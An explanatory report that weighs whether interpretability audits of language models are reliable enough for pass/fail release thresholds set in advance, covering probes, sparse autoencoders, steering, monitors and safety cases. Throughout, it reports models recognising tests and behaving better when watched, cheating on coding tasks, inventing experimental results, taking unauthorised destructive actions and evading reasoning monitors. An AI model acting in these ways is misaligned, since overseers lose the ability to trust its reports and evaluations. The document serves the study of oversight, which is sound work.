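# Whether interpretability audits are ready for pass/fail thresholds fixed in advance

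## What an interpretability audit is and what fixing a pass mark in advance means

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings, usually together with its behaviour, for signs of deception, hidden goals or other problems. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine each transformation. An auditor with access to the activations and weights can look for traces of a problem that never appears in the model's written answers.

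Some developers already publish results of such audits when they release a model. A stronger step would be to promise, before training ends, that a particular audit result will block or permit what comes next. Such a promise is called a pre-committed threshold. It is a numerical limit, with a stated consequence, that the developer sets before anyone can know the audited model's results. It is disputed whether today's audits are reliable enough for such promises, and the answer depends largely on what an audit produces.

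### Why look inside a model at all

The usual way to test a model is to put it in invented situations and record what it does. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, runs a behavioural audit of this kind across thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it the company's most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. But a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which weakens behavioural evidence, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

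Auditors examine a model's internals partly to find out whether it behaves well in general or only when it thinks it is being tested. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, into a coding environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model took the illicit shortcut in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but if the figures hold up, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail a behavioural limit of 20% depending on whether the prompt included that line.

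### Four tools and what comes out of them

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as deception, from a model's activations. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the idea behind probes, which is that a concept such as factuality or harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. One way to find this direction is to take the average activation for examples with the concept and subtract the average for examples without it. If the direction is *w*, the score for a new activation *a* is *w · a*, which measures how far *a* points along *w*. To turn that score into a yes or no, an auditor must choose a cut-off.

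A probe can find only the concepts its makers chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less restricted because nobody tells it which features to learn. It is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large stock, so that *a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a fixed direction and most of the strengths *f* are zero. Researchers then inspect the features and label those that seem to match a recognisable concept. Anthropic used such features while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's account, an automated pipeline sampled training transcripts and monitored features for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task).

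Probes and SAEs show that a concept is present in a model, and steering tests whether it affects behaviour. The auditor adds or subtracts a multiple of some direction in the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, reports that in Mythos Preview, adding directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more frequent and adding negative ones made them rarer. On an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the representation of being tested and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's discussion, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, leaves two explanations open. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would be just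 as wary in real use.

The newest kind of tool turns activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of modules, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or even readable. The researchers still found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies against other methods. *White-Box Interpretability* similarly cautions that the verbalizer Anthropic used on Mythos Preview may confabulate, so auditors give weight to a concept when it recurs at many points in a text.

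| Tool | What it outputs | A number that a rule could use |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | The share of answers that score above a cut-off |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features and their strengths | How often, or how strongly, a chosen feature is active |
| Steering | A changed answer | The difference in the rate of bad behaviour with and without the added direction |
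| Natural language autoencoder | A sentence | None directly; a person or another model must first rate the sentences |

Every tool can therefore produce a number. When a tool's output is sentences, the number is indirect, because it comes from a judge's reading of a description of an activation, and either the description or the judgment can be wrong. With an SAE, somebody has to decide in advance which features count as bad, but the list of features doesn't exist until researchers have trained the SAE.

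### Telling a good alarm from a bad one

Besides having a number, one needs to know how often it is right. The terms for this are easiest to explain with a smoke alarm.

Suppose a tester lights 20 small fires under the alarm and it sounds for 18 of them. Its detection rate, or sensitivity, is 90%. The tester then takes the alarm to 50 rooms where nothing is burning, and it sounds in 5. Its false-alarm rate is 10%. The lit fires correspond to what AI researchers call model organisms, models they deliberately train to have a known fault to see whether an audit finds it. The rooms without fire correspond to clean controls, models or samples that lack the fault. An auditor needs model organisms to measure the detection rate and clean controls to measure the false-alarm rate.

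Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. If a smoke alarm also responds to steam, its score is a good guide to fire only in houses without much steam. Similarly, a deception probe that mostly responds to fiction, or to any mention of lying, has poor construct validity even if it scores well. A related worry is that model organisms, in which researchers install a fault on purpose, may not look the same internally as models whose faults arise by accident, just as a test fire lit with newspaper may not smell like a smouldering cable.

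Audits are like fire alarms in two more ways. Making an alarm more sensitive catches more fires but also produces more false alarms, so whoever sets the sensitivity has to trade missed fires against false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common fires are. If 10 homes in 1,000 are on fire, the alarm above sounds in 9 of them and in 99 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Nobody knows how common hidden goals are in AI models.

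### The five parts of a pass/fail rule

A company could announce on 1 March, with training due to end in June, that it will run a deception probe on a specified set of 2,000 conversations with the finished model and will not release the model if the probe flags more than 2% of them. This announcement has everything a pass/fail rule needs: a measure (the share of conversations flagged), test inputs (the 2,000 conversations), a limit (2%), a consequence (no release) and the date the company fixed them (1 March).

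Leaving out any part lets the company choose the answer later. The measure is the easiest part to leave vague. Researchers fit a probe to the activations of one particular model, and the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin as copies of the model they describe, so in March the tool for the June model can't yet exist. The company can still fix a recipe for building it, including the cut-off above which the probe flags a conversation. The rule then contains two thresholds, one for flagging a conversation and one for failing the model, and loosening either makes it easier for the model to pass. The exact test inputs matter too, because peralice's experiment suggests that one line of prompt may be enough to change a result.

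A developer can't choose the limit sensibly without some idea of how often the audit misses real problems and how often it raises false alarms. The threshold can also be one-sided, so that a bad score blocks the model but a good score does not by itself clear it. This gives less assurance than a full pass/fail rule, but the audit can be less reliable: it can miss some problems as long as it seldom raises false alarms.

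The date when the limit is set also matters. By the time training ends, the developer has paid for the model and can quickly learn its score. If the score is 3%, people preparing for a launch may argue that the limit should be raised to 4%. They may be right, since there are often good reasons to revise a limit, but an outsider can't tell whether they revised it for those reasons or to let the model pass. A limit set before training ends avoids this problem because the people who chose it didn't know what the model would score.

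The rule has to be fixed before the developer sees readings that would let it predict the result. Just before the final audit would be too late, because a pipeline like the one Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview gives the developer readings from the model's internals during training, and someone following them could predict the final score fairly well. The drawback of fixing the rule early is that the model keeps changing afterwards.

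### Interpretability evidence in current system cards

Developers publish audit results mainly in system cards, technical reports that describe how a company developed and tested a model. The field is young. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* says that its evaluations use tools from mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) for the first time. OpenAI and Google also publish system cards, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency of all three companies' cards. Anthropic's use of interpretability, traced below through its 2026 cards, does not show what the other two companies do.

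In June, Anthropic reported a serious interpretability finding without attaching a number to it. The finding appeared in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, released with stricter safeguards as Fable and looser ones as Mythos. The card reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

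By September, Anthropic had a procedure, described in its *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts and used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's decoded internal state differed from what it had written. In one transcript, the model reported that a game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The readouts at those words described an experiment that had never taken place. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, humans reviewed them, and each behaviour received a rating on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state revealed about the model's motivations. The card lists ten patterns, including knowingly inventing results, leaving out a caveat that the model represented as important, and taking an unauthorised action while representing the situation as fake.

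None of this evidence could have been scored against a pass mark as it stood. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so the share of them with a given pattern is little guide to the model's behaviour in general, and the activations all came from an early snapshot, not the finished model. The white-box section (the part on the model's internals) gives no frequencies for the ten patterns and names no result that would have stopped the release. Anthropic's conclusion is qualitative. It says that the patterns match what earlier models showed and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. The same card raises the company's overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the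 rating at "low".

The November card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, comes much closer to a measure that a rule could use. An investigator with interpretability tools again reviews transcripts, this time from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scoring guide, in which a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect an internal state to a concrete choice the model made. The card reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6. For evaluation awareness, that share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

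So there is a measure, along with test inputs and comparable figures for four models. The guide's cut-off of 6 applies to single transcripts. It determines which transcripts count, but not how many may count before some action follows. If someone added that limit now, 40% would fail Mythos 5.2 and pass the other three models, 45% would pass all four, and 30% would fail all four. Each limit sounds reasonable, and anyone choosing one today already knows which models it would have stopped.

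It's also unclear whether a high score is bad. The dimension covers any case in which a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice, so a model that suspects a test would raise the score whether it responded by becoming more careful or by breaking a rule. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. This is a problem of construct validity, because the score may measure awareness quite well and still be a poor measure of danger.

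Interpretability is one of several inputs to the release decision. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. According to the article, the company draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research together. Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, by judging the evidence as a whole rather than applying a rule. Limits can also be vague for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which developers have said stronger safeguards are due. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi asks what result on the biological and cyber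 tests in the same card would have changed Anthropic's mind.

### What a developer might promise instead

People who agree that this arrangement leaves the developer too much discretion can still disagree about the remedy. The most direct option is to commit to imperfect numerical thresholds now and revise them in public. Another is to wait until researchers have validated the measurements, because a limit on an unreliable score gives false assurance or blocks sound models. A third is a procedural commitment, in which the developer promises to carry out and report stated audit steps without committing to what any result will decide. A fourth is a qualitative criterion, a standard stated in words, such as a strong argument that sabotage is unlikely, which someone must then judge. People who worry mainly about who does the judging may prefer an independent adjudicator, a body outside the developer's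 control that decides whether the audit evidence is good enough.

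## The case for committing to numbers now

The case for early thresholds starts from the premise that a developer with several imperfect measures, and no rule about which one counts, will tend to rely on a favourable one. It does not require today's audits to be accurate.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

Suppose a company can audit a finished model in five ways: with a deception probe, a set of SAE features, a steering test, and two different judges that rate natural language readouts. The model has a hidden fault. Each measure catches the fault 80% of the time, so the model passes any one of them with probability 0.2. If the company named a single measure in advance, the faulty model gets through 20% of the time. If the company runs all five and then decides which to rely on, the model needs to pass only one. When the measures err independently, the chance that at least one clears it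 is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The faulty model's chances of passing have more than tripled, although none of the measures got worse. This can happen without anyone cheating, because every tool has known weaknesses, and people who sincerely believe the model is sound will find reasons to trust the tool whose result supports that belief.

Assuming the tools are independent probably overstates the figure, because tools that read the same activations are likely to miss some of the same faults. If all five always agreed, choosing among them afterwards would make no difference, and the figure would stay at 20%. But five is also a low count of the options, since even a single probe requires choosing a layer, a cut-off and test conversations. With ten independent options, the figure is 89%.

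The choice also reduces what an outsider can learn from a pass. If one model in ten has the fault and each measure passes 90% of sound models, a pass on a measure the company named in advance lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.4%. A pass on whichever of the five came out best lowers it only to 7%, because two-thirds of faulty models pass at least one measure, as do nearly all sound ones.

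Published figures show how much a result can depend on the choice of test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied metagaming, their term for a model's reasoning about how someone is grading or watching it, outside the story of the scenario. A grader looked for it in the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. The deployed version metagamed in 58.3% of samples on an impossible coding task and 54.5% on a test that tempts a model to underperform, but in only 2.7% on a test that tempts it to falsify logs. A developer that had promised to keep metagaming below 10%, without naming the test, could truthfully report either a pass or a failure.

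If the company required a pass on all five measures, the faulty model would almost never get through, but a sound model that passes each measure 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. So the company has to commit in advance to how it will combine the measures, as well as to the measures themselves.

A rule also has to fix the number of attempts. *nostalgebraist's shortform* describes a system card in which the developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model, used the results to guide training, and apparently kept going until enough of the evaluations passed. nostalgebraist objects that this procedure guarantees a passing snapshot, so a pass is no longer clear evidence of alignment. A numerical threshold alone doesn't solve this problem. If each of five snapshots has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, the same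 as for five measures. The rule therefore needs to specify which snapshot counts and what happens after a failure.

One objection is that developers sometimes stop a model without any published number. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often pushed ahead without asking permission. This is evidence that judgment can block a release, but it's harder to say how far it generalises. The predecessor was less than a month old, so skipping a version was probably easier for OpenAI than scrapping a long-awaited model would have been, and nobody outside knows how much smaller the regression would have had to be for the release to go ahead. *OpenAI has already ended an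 internal pause* makes a similar complaint about the company's safety reviews. Even if OpenAI follows its process perfectly, outsiders learn nothing, because it has never published the standard that the process applies. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before making a determination.

### A public limit as a spur to better measurement

When an audit has no stated consequence, its errors do the developer little harm. Once a company has promised that a score above 2% blocks a release, a false alarm could hold up a product. The company then has a reason to find out how often sound models score above 2%, to build clean controls, and to check whether a change of wording affects the score. Supporters of capability thresholds hope for a similar effect on tests of dangerous abilities.

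Publishing a number also makes it easier to criticize. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* claims that there is almost no literature on what the standards for such decisions should be, and predicts that companies will decide everything ad hoc unless those standards are debated. A published limit of 2% may be wrong, but people can argue that it should be 1% or that the probe measures the wrong thing, which is difficult to do when the standard is unstated.

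The idea of requiring developers to understand how their models work goes back at least to 2023, when Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that behavioural tests would struggle to expose a model that was deceiving its testers. Hubinger proposed evaluating how well developers understand the model they have trained, but treated how to measure that understanding as an unsolved problem. The proposal is therefore a precursor to later demands for a standard, but it doesn't include a numerical threshold. Probes, SAEs and natural language autoencoders have since given developers more to measure, although a score on any of them covers less than the understanding Hubinger wanted.

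Pressure to meet a threshold may raise the score without improving the measure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes, may teach the model to avoid detection. A sensible commitment would include a promise to keep the audit out of training, but that solves only part of the problem. A developer that discards every snapshot with a bad score is selecting for models that pass, even if the score never enters the training objective. The promise is still worth having, because selection among a few snapshots exerts far less pressure than training does.

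### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better audits is risky because the other evidence about models appears to be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

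The log-falsification test on o3 shows what the loss could look like. Between a late stage of training and deployment, the share of samples with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which, and they are using models' written reasoning to validate other ways of detecting metagaming while that is still possible.

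The same check would be useful for an interpretability audit. A probe for test recognition is much easier to validate when the model's output sometimes states that it is in a test. If models stop producing such statements, researchers lose a convenient way to check the probe's results. This supports measuring now more strongly than committing now, since a laboratory could do all of this work without promising anything. The case for committing now also needs the premise that developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Nobody can yet offer a validated limit, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect one is a developer's judgment of evidence that is getting weaker.

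### Blocking on a bad score without clearing on a good one

The most defensible version of the proposal is the one-sided threshold, which suits an audit that misses a lot. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a serious hidden fault, and an audit that detects only 40% of the faulty ones. How useful the rule is then depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Faulty models blocked | Sound models blocked | Chance that a blocked model is faulty | Chance that a passed model is faulty |
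|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 69% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 40 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 18% | 7.7% |

These rates are invented. In the first row, a block is strong evidence of a fault because it raises the chance of one from 10% to 69%. A pass is weak evidence against a fault because it lowers the chance only to 6.4%. In the second row, most blocks are mistakes.

So the rule avoids false reassurance only if nobody treats a pass as clearance, and people are likely to. A statement in a system card that a model met its deception limit will sound like good news about deception, even if a footnote says otherwise. A team short of time may skip another check because the model has already passed this one. In the example, 60 faulty models would be released with a passing score. Redwood Research adds that if models often know they are being audited and can strategically hide their misalignment,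 even a coherently misaligned model should be expected to get a clean alignment assessment. An audit of internals may be harder to fool than a test of behaviour, but someone would have to demonstrate that for the particular audit.

A developer can reduce the danger by requiring separate positive evidence before release and by reporting the audit's miss rate next to every pass. Developers would rather not put a statement such as "The model passed an audit that misses 60% of known faults" in a launch announcement, which is a good reason to require it.

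Making the limit one-sided does not reduce false alarms. The 18 sound models in the first row are still blocked, and each block may mean losing months of work and whatever good the model would have done. False alarms also weaken the commitment, because after the second one a company will want to loosen the limit, and outsiders will again have to guess why it changed.

### The decision rule in Anthropic's 2024 sketch

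The most explicit decision rule of this kind comes from Roger Grosse's 2024 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The post sketches three safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. They concern a hypothetical model whose developers can no longer rule out that it could sabotage their work or oversight. The first relies on interpretability.

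The imagined developers train SAEs, or something similar, on every layer of the model. They list human concepts relevant to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and search for matching features. A weaker, more trusted model labels the features, and experiments with prompts and steering identify features that become active when the model is made to misbehave. People then examine the candidates and sort them into two groups. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may matter if they are active often. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be active very rarely in harmless situations.

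The developers monitor both groups while the model is in use, inside and outside the company:

- When a feature of moderate concern is active, the system highlights it to the user and, with the user's permission, logs the context for analysis.
- When a feature of high concern is active, the system ends the session.
- If such features activate more than a handful of times across the whole deployment, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
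- If researchers catch the model attempting a plan that would have been extremely harmful, the developers stop using it and closely related models, and make the finding public.

This is nearly a complete pass/fail rule. It has a measure, inputs (all real use), consequences and a date before deployment. Only the limit is vague, since "a handful" is not a number. The rule is also extremely strict. Suppose a handful means five and the model handles 100 million sessions. The features could then be mistakenly active in at most one session in 20 million. Even a detector that erred once in a million sessions would produce about 100 false alarms and end the deployment. Grosse notes that a feature for harmful intent will presumably be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. This may be hard to separate from real planning, so a suitable set of high-concern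 features may not exist.

Converting the rule into a rate, such as one activation per million sessions, would make it fairer to a popular model. But a rate permits more activations as use grows, and for a catastrophic plan, the absolute number of attempts is what matters.

The rule alone is one-sided, because it only covers withdrawing the model when the monitored features activate. Under the wider safety case, the developers would also treat a lack of activation as evidence of safety, because the central claim is that the model could not carry out sabotage without activating those features. That claim needs a high detection rate, so the sketch includes a plan to test the detectors on model organisms. Someone who doubts the claim could still adopt the withdrawal rule without treating inactive features as evidence of safety.

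Grosse presented all the evidence in the sketch as hypothetical and said nothing in the post was a commitment or a plan. The post sets no target for acceptable risk. It also gives no probability bounds, because Grosse thought different research trajectories could justify very different degrees of confidence. Grosse also thought none of the three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage. The sketch shows that someone can write a fairly precise rule for internal features, but it gives no evidence that the rule would work.

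### OpenAI's blocking thresholds and its monitoring rule

Two years later OpenAI recommended blocking thresholds for real training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and says it expects its early guidelines to change.

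OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

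The closest the sources come to a pre-committed threshold is a report in The Indian Express that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set specific blocking thresholds. 卜 calls this metagaming, in which the model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. Neither account gives a number or mentions probes or any other reading of internals. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured metagaming in March, they relied on written reasoning, which a model could stop providing. A limit on written metagaming alone could therefore become easier to pass as the problem got worse.

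Metagaming also doesn't obviously predict bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings *more* often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the company. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production. A limit on metagaming makes more sense as a safeguard for the other tests. If a model recognises too many of them, their results are hard to trust in either direction, and the developer should improve the tests before going on. A block on these grounds wouldn't mean that the model had behaved badly, and the developer could lift it by building more realistic tests.

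The same OpenAI post, which discusses the GPT-6.2 models of November, states no numerical limit. It says that OpenAI uses misalignment flags during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run, and that it bases training and deployment decisions on much more than fixed test scores.

OpenAI has a working one-sided rule that uses a model's internals, although the number it fixes is a time limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. Likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected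 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

The default here is to stop, even when the evidence is uncertain. A model isn't cleared just because the classifiers flag nothing. False alarms are tolerable because investigators filter them first, and because a mistaken pause can end as soon as somebody finds the mistake. Blocking a release has much larger consequences, and a mistaken block can't be discovered as quickly, so a release threshold needs a considerably lower false-alarm rate than a rule that pauses one activity.

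## The case for waiting until the measurements are validated

Someone can want audits to influence releases and still think it is too early to set numerical thresholds. The strongest version of this view is that a limit on an unvalidated measure is worse than no limit. When a developer relies on judgment, outsiders know this and can ask for the reasons. A numerical limit moves that judgment into the design of the measure, where few people can check it, and makes the result look like a fact about the model.

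Four worries support this view, and each needs its own reply. The score may not measure the property it is named for. A pass may give false assurance. A fixed threshold may lead developers to optimize for the score instead of the property. An early rule may also tie the field to methods it would otherwise soon abandon.

### Scores that measure something else

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly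 8%. A company that had promised to release the model only if the rate was below 1% could have released it after the original tests, even though they provided very little information about its alignment.

The misleading score here came from a behavioural test, and an interpretability tool exposed it, so the case partly supports interpretability. But the 8% measured with steering isn't the model's true rate either, because steering only partly removed the problem and stronger steering might have produced a different figure. Anyone setting a limit on the steered rate would first have to decide how strongly to steer the model.

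Tools that read internals directly can also measure the wrong thing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God". It might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. If a feature labelled "intent to deceive" is equally loose, a threshold on its activity would limit something nobody has identified. Features can also be too narrow. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists a known fault of sparse autoencoders called absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a concept stays inactive in some cases where the concept is present.

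A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure the property in its name. If a badly labelled feature were much more active in models that later cheated, a limit on it would still catch cheats. But somebody has to show that the score predicts cheating, and the relationship can stop holding when models change, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. Medicine has had similar trouble with drugs that improved a test result without helping patients. A mislabelled score can therefore support a threshold once it has a record of successful predictions, but a new audit measure doesn't have one yet.

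### What a pass leaves out

An audit can clear a model only of problems that its methods can detect. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, an audit that found no worrying feature would have searched at most about 3% of the model's concepts. The missing concepts are probably the rarer ones, which could include a plan to get around one company's oversight, since such a plan would be rare and specific.

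Commenters on Nanda's May 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* discuss how much of a model auditors would have to understand to rule out deception. One suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replies that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that researchers try to explain.

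One-sided thresholds are the obvious response. Their supporters can add that leaving out the number doesn't prevent false assurance, since the verbal conclusion in Anthropic's September system card could also falsely reassure a reader. But the main protection against misreading a pass under a one-sided rule is a miss rate reported next to it, and a developer can't report that rate until someone has measured it.

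### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. As one commenter on Nanda's post points out, companies put much effort into making a model's written answers look friendly, so its activations may be a more faithful guide than its text. A release limit on activations would give developers a reason to put the same effort into making those look good.

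A limit on one deception probe could favour training methods that happen to produce kinds of deception the probe doesn't detect, even if nobody intends this. A similar concern arose over perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI suggested that perplexity could help the industry pace its progress, a proposal thezvi discusses in *AI #197*. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity is easy to game, misses much of what makes models capable, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

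The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built AI agents that tried to fix ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and repeated the process to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If Goodhart's law always applied in full, the scores would have improved without any improvement in behaviour.

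Optimising for a measure can improve what it is meant to track, but the cases that show this involved well-understood failures with objective tests, and the checks were behavioural. They don't show whether a model trained to satisfy a probe would become more honest or merely harder to read. A developer could check by keeping a second audit hidden from everyone involved in development. If the public audit's score improved and the hidden one's did not, that would suggest gaming, provided the two audits had agreed before anyone began optimising for the public one.

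### Rules that outlast their methods

Interpretability methods have changed a lot since Grosse's 2024 safety-case sketch, so a company that had committed to its limits on SAE features might now be bound to an outdated test. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, different teams that mapped the same model reported different features, and attempts to use the maps for work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) notes that simple steering worked better than complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 investigation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he was "a big convert to probes", the simplest of these tools. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, a method that Fraser-Taliente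 and colleagues published only in May 2026.

Even the reason for using SAEs is now disputed. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. Preliminary audits of one open model suggested that roughly 90% of what Cammarata calls neuron poles have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports reactions ranging from "one of the most important single days in deep learning history" to indifference among some specialists, and takes a view between the two. If Cammarata is right, the best audit of 2027 may examine neurons directly, and a company that had committed to auditing with SAE features would have to keep a worse audit or break its commitment.

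An expiry date would address most of the worry about lock-in. A threshold can apply to one named model and lapse after its release. It can also require a level of performance, such as catching a stated share of model organisms, and leave the choice of tool open. But the company regains its discretion each time a rule lapses. A better default would keep the old limit in force until the company publishes a replacement and shows that it does at least as well on the same model organisms. With that addition, lock-in looks like the weakest of the four worries, because it supports making rules short-lived but is only a weak reason to have no rules.

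### What "validated" would have to mean

People who advise waiting need to say what would end the wait. An audit measure should count as validated when its results match known faults, its false-alarm rate has been measured, different auditors get the same result, and the explanation behind it passes causal tests.

Agreement with known faults means that auditors find problems that researchers planted, without being told what to look for. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted an alignment problem in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-deployment audits can catch models trained to overtly sabotage the company. Overt sabotage is relatively easy to detect, so a validated measure would also need results on subtle faults and on faults that nobody planted.

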